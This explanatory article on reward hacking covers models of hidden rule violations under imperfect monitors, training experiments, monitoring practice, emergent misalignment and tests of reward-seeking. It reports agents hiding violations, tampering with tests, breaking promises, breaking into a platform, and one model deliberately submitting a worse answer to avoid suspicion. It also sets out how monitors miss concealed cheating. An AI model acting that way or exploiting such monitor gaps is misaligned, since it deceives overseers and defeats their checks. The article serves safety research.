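So far, the camera has had a fixed detection rate. But some violations are harder to detect than others, and a penalty gives the agent an incentive to commit those instead. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) builds a simple model of this, borrowing from evolutionary biology, where eliminating the individuals that a defence recognizes can favour those it misses.

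An agent in this model faces tasks worth a reward of 1, of which 30% have no legitimate solution. On each task it does one of four things. It works honestly, breaks the rules openly, breaks them in a way that the monitor detects less often, or reports that the task cannot be solved. In Hochberg's example, honest work costs 0.05, a violation costs 0.01 and hiding it costs another 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of open violations and 10% of hidden ones. A detected violation loses the reward but incurs no further fine. The payoffs are:

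| Action | No penalty | Penalty | No reward for any violation | Penalty, and 1 for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest work on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open violation | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Hidden violation | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Reporting a solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reporting an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

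Without a penalty, open violations get the highest reward on every task. The penalty reduces that reward to 0.09. If the agent can solve the task, honest work then becomes the best option, as the designer wanted. If it can't, honest work gets no reward and a hidden violation gets 0.87.

An agent is often unsure whether a task can be solved. If it thinks a task has probability w of being unsolvable, honest work earns an average reward of 0.95(1 − w), which falls below 0.87 once w passes about 8%. So the penalty makes honest work the better choice only when the agent is at least 92% confident of a solution, and hidden violations can spread to solvable tasks that look doubtful.

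The monitor's own reports would not show this. In the example, the share of episodes it flags falls from 29% to 3% after the penalty, while hidden violations settle at 30% of all episodes. Hochberg suggests running a separate monitor that is not used in training. If that monitor detected 60% of hidden violations, it would flag 18% of episodes, and the designer would see that the two monitors disagree. The test fails if both monitors miss the same violations.

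Withholding the reward is enough to stop hidden violations on unsolvable tasks only if the monitor detects more than 97% of them. Adding a fine can make up for weaker detection. If the monitor detects 10% of hidden violations and raises no false alarms, the fine has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. If it also flags 5% of honest episodes, the fine has to exceed 17.4 times the reward. If it flags 10% of honest episodes, no fine is enough, because it flags honest behaviour as often as hidden violations. As in the courier example, the size of the penalty needed depends on the difference between the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Unlike the courier, Hochberg's agent cannot avoid false alarms by giving up, because the monitor can flag that too.

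The model compares payoffs, but an agent in training may never try the action with the highest payoff often enough to learn it. Hochberg also trained small neural networks on the same payoffs. When hidden violations made up about 1% of behaviour at the start, they typically became the main behaviour on unsolvable tasks after about 250 updates. This took about 1,950 updates when they started at 0.3%, and about 18,450 at 0.1%. In 7 of the 20 runs at 0.1%, it didn't happen within 20,000 updates. A penalty can therefore appear to work for a long time, and in a short training run it may actually work.

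### Removing the reward or paying for honest reports

Hochberg compares two ways of changing the payoffs. One is to make sure that a violation earns nothing, whether or not anyone detects it. For example, if a coding agent has been rewriting its tests, the designer can lock the test files and score the code on tests that the agent never sees. Both kinds of violation then have negative payoffs, and hiding a violation only lowers its payoff further.

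Repairing the reward works when a violation earns reward without achieving the task. It is less useful when the violation does achieve the task. A courier that crosses the lawn still delivers the parcel, and the designer cannot stop rewarding such deliveries without knowing which ones they are. Even for coding tasks, designers can repair only the flaws they find.

The other change is to reward the agent for honestly reporting that it cannot do the task. Suppose the courier's camera has d = 0.2 and f = 0.1, and the penalty is λ = 50. On ordinary days, taking the path returns 5 on average and crossing the lawn returns 4, so the robot obeys. When roadworks close the path, crossing still returns 4 and staying at home returns 0, so the robot crosses. Without a reward for reporting, the designer would have to raise λ above 70 to prevent this. But if the robot can report a closed path for a reward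 of 4.5, it reports during roadworks and still prefers to deliver on ordinary days.

That reward has to lie between 4 and 5, which leaves little room for error. Hochberg's example leaves even less, because a report must earn more than the 0.87 that a hidden violation earns, while honest work on a solvable task earns 0.95. If reports earned 1 and nobody checked them, an agent would report every task as unsolvable. The developer therefore checks a share of the reports and gives no reward for false ones.

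Checking more reports can make the agent's behavior worse. With 20% of reports checked, a hidden violation remains the best option for tasks that the agent thinks have an 8% to 35% chance of being unsolvable. An honest but mistaken report on such a task may receive no reward, so the checks discourage reports that the developer wants. With 10% checked, the agent reports tasks that it should have tried. With about 14% checked, a hidden violation is never the best option, but the developer can calculate that figure only by knowing how often the monitor misses violations.

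When the reward for reports begins can also matter. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network, 50 of 100 runs still ended in hidden violations when the penalty and the reward for reports began together. When the reward began first, 98 of 100 ended in honest reports. One likely reason is that training on solvable tasks, where a report is false, makes the network less likely to report, so it rarely reports by the time doing so would increase its reward.

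### When no penalty is large enough

The economists Gans and Holden model an agent that chooses how much effort to spend on hiding a violation. The designer audits a random share of runs and sets the severity of the sanction. Rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided that evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot find out in advance which runs the designer will audit, and the sanction can exceed the reward for the task.

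To find the share of runs that must be audited, the designer can divide the net gain from each way of breaking the rule by the probability that an audit detects it, then divide the largest result by the sanction. Suppose a camera runs on random days and, when running, always catches an ordinary crossing, which gains the robot 4. The robot can also give up 1 of that gain to cross in a way that the running camera catches only 10% of the time. The results are 4/1 = 4 and 3/0.1 = 30, so if the camera runs on 1% of days, the sanction has to exceed 30/0.01 = 3,000.

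If the robot could make the crossing undetectable by spending 1, the second figure would be infinite, and neither daily audits nor any sanction would stop it. The designer would have to improve the evidence, make hiding more expensive, or reduce what the robot gains from the violation, for example by giving credit for stopping. If the robot can pay to learn the camera's schedule, a larger sanction also can no longer replace frequent audits.

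Gans and Holden find that stronger auditing deters some agents but leads those that still break the rule to put more effort into hiding it, which can lower the share of them that the designer catches. A fall in detections is therefore hard to interpret in their model, as in Hochberg's.

The two analyses seem to disagree about penalties mainly because they define the word differently. Hochberg's basic penalty only takes away the task reward, which Gans and Holden also find inadequate. If a task has no permitted solution and attempting to cheat has no other downside, cheating under this penalty never does worse than stopping, and does better unless detection is certain. In both analyses, a large enough fine can work if the monitor still detects hidden violations often enough. Both also favour rewarding agents for stopping.

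Both also discuss the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the worst sanction they expected was to lose credit for the task. Gans and Holden conclude that the sanction was too small and that the grader, fixed in advance, was worth learning about. The agents also responded to a check that did not exist, which they had inferred from a published description of the test. Payoffs learned in training therefore only partly explain an agent's behavior when it can read about how people will judge it.

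The most important assumption in Gans and Holden's analysis is that the agent correctly understands the odds of an audit. A person can learn of a £1,000 fine for fare-dodging by reading the rules, but an agent trained by trial and error has to receive a penalty to learn from it. If the designer audits 1% of runs and 5% of runs contain a violation, only about one run in 2,000 brings a penalty, and standardizing the rewards would then remove most of its effect. Severe but rare penalties may suit agents that reason about stated rules better than agents that learn only from their scores.

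Hochberg chose the model's detection rates and costs for illustration, which is a weakness of the model. Hochberg compares it with nine published experiments and finds them broadly consistent with it, but none measured either the rates or the costs.

### Penalties from imperfect monitors in experiments

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, is the most direct test. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that lets the model replace the function that tests its code. The model almost never did this at first, but after training without any intervention, it did so on 79% of test problems.

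The developers then used several monitors during training. When a monitor flagged an attempt, they either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer or left the attempt out of training, which they call screening. They ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept reward hacking at about zero, and screening kept it at 0.9%. In both cases the model became better at programming than one trained without the loophole. The developers then flipped some of the monitor's verdicts at random. With 90% of verdicts correct, the penalty failed in one of three runs, and hacking averaged 15%.

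A monitor that is right nine times out of ten might be too weak. If a correct answer earns 1, a flagged attempt loses 1, and we ignore the small bonus for correct formatting, a hack earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p − 0.1, because the monitor wrongly penalizes a tenth of honest attempts. Honest work therefore has the higher average reward only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. If the monitor is right 70% of the time, that threshold is 60%. Hochberg's agent has the same problem, since the penalty favors honest work mainly where it is likely to succeed.

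The developers gave a similar explanation for the failed run. A few hacks escaped the penalty and correct answers were rare, so the average hack still earned more than the average honest attempt. By this calculation, a larger penalty would have helped. At 90% accuracy, any penalty above 1.25 makes hacking worse than an honest attempt with no chance of success.

But payoffs do not predict individual runs well. The only penalty run in which hacking rose above 20% used the 90% monitor, although less accurate monitors gave hacking a larger advantage. Most runs either avoided hacking completely or ended with the model hacking 40% to 60% of the time. The outcome may depend largely on whether the model happens to find the loophole when the monitor misses it, and three runs are too few to measure how likely that is.

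Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. One monitor, a language model acting as judge, was correct in only about half of its verdicts during training. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so its penalties gave some protection, but its many false alarms made the model being trained worse at programming. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs. Across all the monitors, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening, but screening reduced programming ability by about 2.3 percentage points less.

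The Qwen team, which develops the Chinese company Alibaba's language models, reports a larger example in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team was training a coding agent to fix real software bugs, and the agent sometimes looked up the published fix. A monitor compared each run with a list of known shortcuts, and the training program penalized the relevant part of any run that matched. Another model reviewed samples throughout training so that the team could add new shortcuts to the list. These are averages over three benchmarks:

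| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a known shortcut | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Tasks passed with a known shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Tasks passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All tasks passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a designer who looked only at that number would have preferred the agent that cheated. The penalty greatly reduced known shortcuts but did not end them, and Rogero summarizes the result the same way. The effect on unknown shortcuts is harder to determine because the same monitor supplied the penalties and measured the outcome, so a run that used a shortcut missing from the list counts as honest in this table.

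The Qwen team's earlier data also give some support to removing the reward. Before adding the monitor, the team closed several loopholes in the training environment. After that, runs in which the agent tampered with tests passed 47% of the time, and runs in which it tampered with the scoring program passed 41% of the time, compared with an average of 60%. Closing the loopholes did not prevent the agent from retrieving finished solutions, and runs in which it did so passed 72% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, since an agent may tamper with tests mostly on tasks it is failing anyway.

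Other experiments show that a penalty's effect depends on its strength and on the quality of the monitor. Hochberg describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which limited training against a monitor improved a model's behaviour, but with prolonged training the model kept cheating and became harder to catch. Also in 2025, Cundy and Gleave penalized models for answers that a lie detector flagged. The models deceived in more than 85% of their answers when the detector was less accurate, but answered honestly when it was more accurate.

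Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study. It rewarded coding models for passing a visible test and penalized them when a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, indicated deception. Hochberg counted the runs whose final model passed the visible test much more often than it passed all the tests, with a gap of over 30 percentage points. He included 29 runs without a penalty for comparison:

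| Penalty weight | Runs with a large gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Stronger penalties were associated with better behaviour, as measured by tests rather than by the probe. The probe's scores were a poor guide to which models to trust. Of the 119 runs that ended with a low deception score, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points.

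### Why OpenAI leaves flagged rewards unchanged

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several layers of checks the company uses to monitor its own agents, from probes of a model's internal activity to human responders. When these monitors flag a sample from reinforcement learning, the sample keeps its reward and stays in training. According to Hochberg, the company's stated reason is that penalizing flagged samples could favour misbehaviour that the monitors do not detect.

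Keeping the monitors' verdicts out of training makes a fall in flags better evidence that behaviour has improved. That evidence is weaker if the company uses the same monitors to decide which version of a model to release, because this also selects for versions whose violations the monitors miss.

It also has a drawback. A violation that earned a high reward still earns it after someone has noticed, so training keeps strengthening it. If the courier's designer photographs every crossing but never acts on the photographs, crossing still returns 14 and taking the path returns 10. The photographs help only if the designer uses them to change something else, such as by putting up a fence.

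OpenAI does use some penalties. Hochberg reports that after the July incident, it began expanding the separate graders that score its models' work, so that they judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. The new graders also credit a model for recognizing that a task is broken, asking what was meant, or stopping without doing harm. If the graders lower the reward when they detect misconduct, they create the incentives in Hochberg's model, and OpenAI will need the monitors it kept out of training to find out what its models learned.

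## Does rule-following learned from rewards carry over to new situations?

An agent can finish training with a perfect record and still break the rule at the next house it visits. Suppose the courier trained only at houses with a camera that flags every crossing, for a penalty of 5, and ended up always taking the path. At least three policies fit that record:

| Situation | Keep off lawns | Keep off lawns that have a camera | Do whatever will score best |
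|---|---|---|---|
| Training: camera, penalty of 5 | Path | Path | Path |
| New house without a camera | Path | Lawn | Lawn |
| New house with a camera, but only speed earns reward | Path | Path | Lawn |

All three return 10 on every training trip, so no calculation based on returns can favour one over another, even after more trips to the same houses. Which one the robot learns depends on other things, such as how it behaved before training and what it happened to try early on.

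In the coin experiment, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level earned the same reward because the coin was always at that end during training. Moving the coin around during training would have separated the two goals. The courier's designer could likewise send the robot to houses with no visible camera and penalize crossings there too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that that remedy does little against an agent that does whatever will score best. If the agent correctly predicts what each new training situation rewards, it earns full reward there too, so training has nothing to correct. They call this tendency reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's work.

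Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes the boat that circled for points as hacking without reward-seeking, because the agent had no concept of a grader. An example of reward-seeking without hacking is a coding model that could rig its tests but leaves them alone because it expects a grader to catch it. Since that model behaves as intended, its designer would conclude that the penalty had worked.

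*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that ordinary training can favour agents that follow rules only under certain conditions. When breaking a rule still increases reward after expected penalties, an agent gets more reward by treating the rule as an obstacle than as evidence of what its designers want. Separate alignment training may not undo this, because an agent that can tell it apart from task training can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. The paper analyses incentives, so it shows what training can favour but not how often real models learn it.

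### Misbehaviour that spreads from hacking

Rewards can also change behaviour that nobody scored. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about a model that had learned to hack real coding environments. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly.

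Anthropic's researchers then trained the model with human feedback, a standard way to make models behave well. The misbehaviour disappeared from casual chats but persisted in more complex tasks. When training consists of chats, a model that behaves well in chats and badly elsewhere still gets full reward. Anthropic later gave much the same explanation for the blackmail in its fictional test scenarios.

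*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found the effect outside Anthropic's models too, in some training runs of open models, including one with 7 billion parameters. The most extreme examples came from models that had received a prompt about hacking, but some models trained on synthetic documents misbehaved more often overall. Broad misbehaviour was also more common in runs where the model reasoned about the hack than in runs where it hacked without discussing it. This suggests that how a model interprets its own behaviour affects how far that behaviour generalises.

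Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea. During training, the developer tells the model that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks and receives the reward, but it is following its instructions. Without that permission, each rewarded hack also makes the model more willing to act against what people asked of it. Højmark and colleagues say this approach narrows the gap between what the developer intends and what the reward favours. According to Rogero, developers can also see where their environments can be hacked, since the model has no reason to hold back.

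For the courier, inoculation would mean telling it, "On this practice course, you may cross the lawn." Unlike a penalty, this leaves the returns at 14 for crossing and 10 for the path, and changes only what the robot's instructions permit. If changing the instructions alters how the robot behaves elsewhere, then returns alone do not determine what an agent learns.

Rogero calls inoculation prompting a more successful remedy than human feedback, but adds that nobody understands well why it works and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. Inoculation prompting is not meant to stop the model from hacking its training environment.

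In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, training afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting. Each remedy could appear to work on standard tests, but when the prompt contained certain triggers, the models misbehaved as broadly as models trained without it. The inoculation experiments also showed that such triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance.

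A standard test can easily miss misbehaviour that depends on a trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves on 40% of prompts that contain the trigger and on no others, and one test prompt in 1,000 contains it. The measured rate is then 0.04%. But a customer whose prompts routinely contain the trigger would see misbehaviour about 40% of the time.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a rule-follower and a reward-seeker behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a test has to make them behave differently. The simplest way is to mention the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, describes a case in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

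Such prompts are unreliable tests because a capable model may suspect a trap. One model in the study decided to side with the user because it expected graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They wrote a description of a fictional world, had a language model expand it into about 4,600 articles, memos, textbook pages and similar documents, and trained the models to predict that text. The documents described what various parties wanted but never showed a model acting on those wishes, so the trained models could not simply copy the behaviour.

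Their early attempts described the wishes of one party at a time, and this failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and the user prefers the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

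gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the user wants f

The gap is zero if the model ignores both the grader and the user, 100 percentage points if it always follows the grader, and −100 if it always follows the user. The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither style made the code better.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was paired with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two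 of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

Another experiment used a choice that matters more. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

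| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Documents saying that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed little, which is consistent with the model having already assumed this. When the documents said that the grader wanted honesty, the model kept its word in 91% of runs, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A designer who saw only those runs would have called the model honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

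Training on hacks also enlarged the gap. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. With this training, the average gap in the grader's favour for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models seem to have picked up something more general than how to edit test files.

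To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified the party for all three models. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that its training was too weak to overcome the base model's existing preference. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

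Even a model with a large grader gap may not value reward above everything else. One argument in the online discussion *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* is that o3 probably would not seize control of its own reward if it could, and that it wants to "solve the task" only in certain coding contexts. On this view, the evidence counts against models being pure reward-seekers, but training could still make capable models partly pursue whatever it selects for.

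### An attempt to repeat the result

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a student on an AI safety engineering course, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The student did not find the effect. "RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

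Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, followed one training run through four versions of a commercial model, while the Olmo project compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 study changed all of the model's parameters to teach the new beliefs, while the Olmo project trained adapters, small sets of added parameters. Adapters alone cannot explain the result, because Højmark and colleagues also used them on gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps. Differences in the amount and kind of reinforcement learning may matter more. Longer training on tasks where a model scores higher by guessing what the grader rewards gives it more opportunity to learn to do so.

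Another possibility is that Olmo does follow its grader and the documents failed to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only reflect a poor setup. The null result would be much more convincing if the method found a large gap in a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader and none in the ordinary model. For now, the o3 result shows that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, and the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that it always does.

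Reinforcement learning did change Olmo in a related respect. Olmo 3.1's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model differs from its predecessor only in having had about three more weeks of this training. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that the newer model stated about twice as often that it might be undergoing a test. A model has to notice a test before it can behave differently under testing, although noticing a test is not the same as trying to please the grader.

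### Broken rules and misread rules

Some apparent violations occur because the agent and the designer read a rule differently. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a very strong program. The instructions presented the game as a test of "your ability" to play, and only a win scored. Astra used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

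Hoang then asked what "your ability" covers. A model trained to use tools might reasonably count the tools it finds. So Hoang added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, without mentioning engines. Astra read the file at the start of each of five games, never touched the engine, and lost every time. Hoang next tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five best in ten new games each. These are some of the results:

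| Wording | Games with the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability", with no definition | 20 of 20 |
| Long definition in a separate file | 0 of 5 |
| Separate file containing only "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Separate file containing only "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |

When the rule was clear, Astra gave up an easy win, so it was not pursuing the score above everything else. The experiment doesn't show why it obeyed. A rule-follower would have stopped using the engine because the definition excluded it, but a reward-seeker might also have stopped if it took the definition as a hint that somebody would check. The silence about the engine is also ambiguous, since a model that thought engines were allowed might have seen no reason to mention them.

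General appeals to honesty seem to work less well than definitions. In a 2025 test by METR that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked its task in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the model was told not to cheat, 70% when it was told not to reward hack, and 95% when it was asked to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. None of these requests specified which methods counted as cheating. The model and task differed from Hoang's, so the contrast is only suggestive. Unclear wording can't explain every violation, because the office agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often wrote a rule down before they broke it.

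Training can affect how an agent interprets an unclear rule. Suppose a model concludes in some attempts that engines are allowed and in others that they aren't. If only wins earn reward, the attempts with the permissive reading score higher, and training strengthens the reasoning behind it. Baum concludes more generally that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward never evaluates the reasoning.

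The distinction affects the remedy. If the agent misread the rule, clearer wording may be enough, and unlike a penalty, it doesn't reward the agent for hiding violations. But clear wording is hard to guarantee. In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long objects that a researcher can try every phrasing and see which works, while someone using the agent for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

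### What a fall in cheating would show

Rates of cheating depend heavily on what researchers count. Rogero collects these measurements from 2026:

| Published | Agents | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, by METR | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | Attempts that included an effort to hack | About 80% |
| June, by Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on published software bugs | Successful fixes that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
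| August, by Transluce | Coding agents in real user sessions | Severe cases of overstating success or evading oversight | Nearly 2% |

These figures describe different agents, tasks and kinds of misconduct, so they do not form a downward trend. The highest comes from difficult test tasks, while the lowest covers only the worst cases in ordinary use.

More recent news is encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report in early December that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A large drop on the same tasks, measured in the same way, would be good evidence that the models behave better on that kind of work, and their users would benefit whatever the cause.

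Whether the improvement carries over to other work depends on its cause. The tasks may have become easy for stronger models. Thaman found, using a benchmark that Rogero cites, that models may start hacking again on harder versions. Test developers may also have closed the loopholes that earlier models used, which lowers the hacking rate without changing what a model would do if it found a new loophole.

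Models may also have become better at recognizing tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that found that newer open models more often write that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are. Some of this awareness never appears in a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

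Finally, cheating may continue in forms that are harder to detect, as happens in Hochberg's model when penalties apply mainly to open violations. Højmark and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Researchers can test these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If cheating returns on harder tasks, the earlier tasks had become too easy to reveal it. If it returns when a test looks more like ordinary work, the models were probably responding to signs of testing. If a monitor not used in training finds violations that the usual monitor misses, the models have changed how they cheat. And if cheating stays low even in copies that have learned that the grader rewards cheating, the good behaviour does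 not depend on the model expecting a score.
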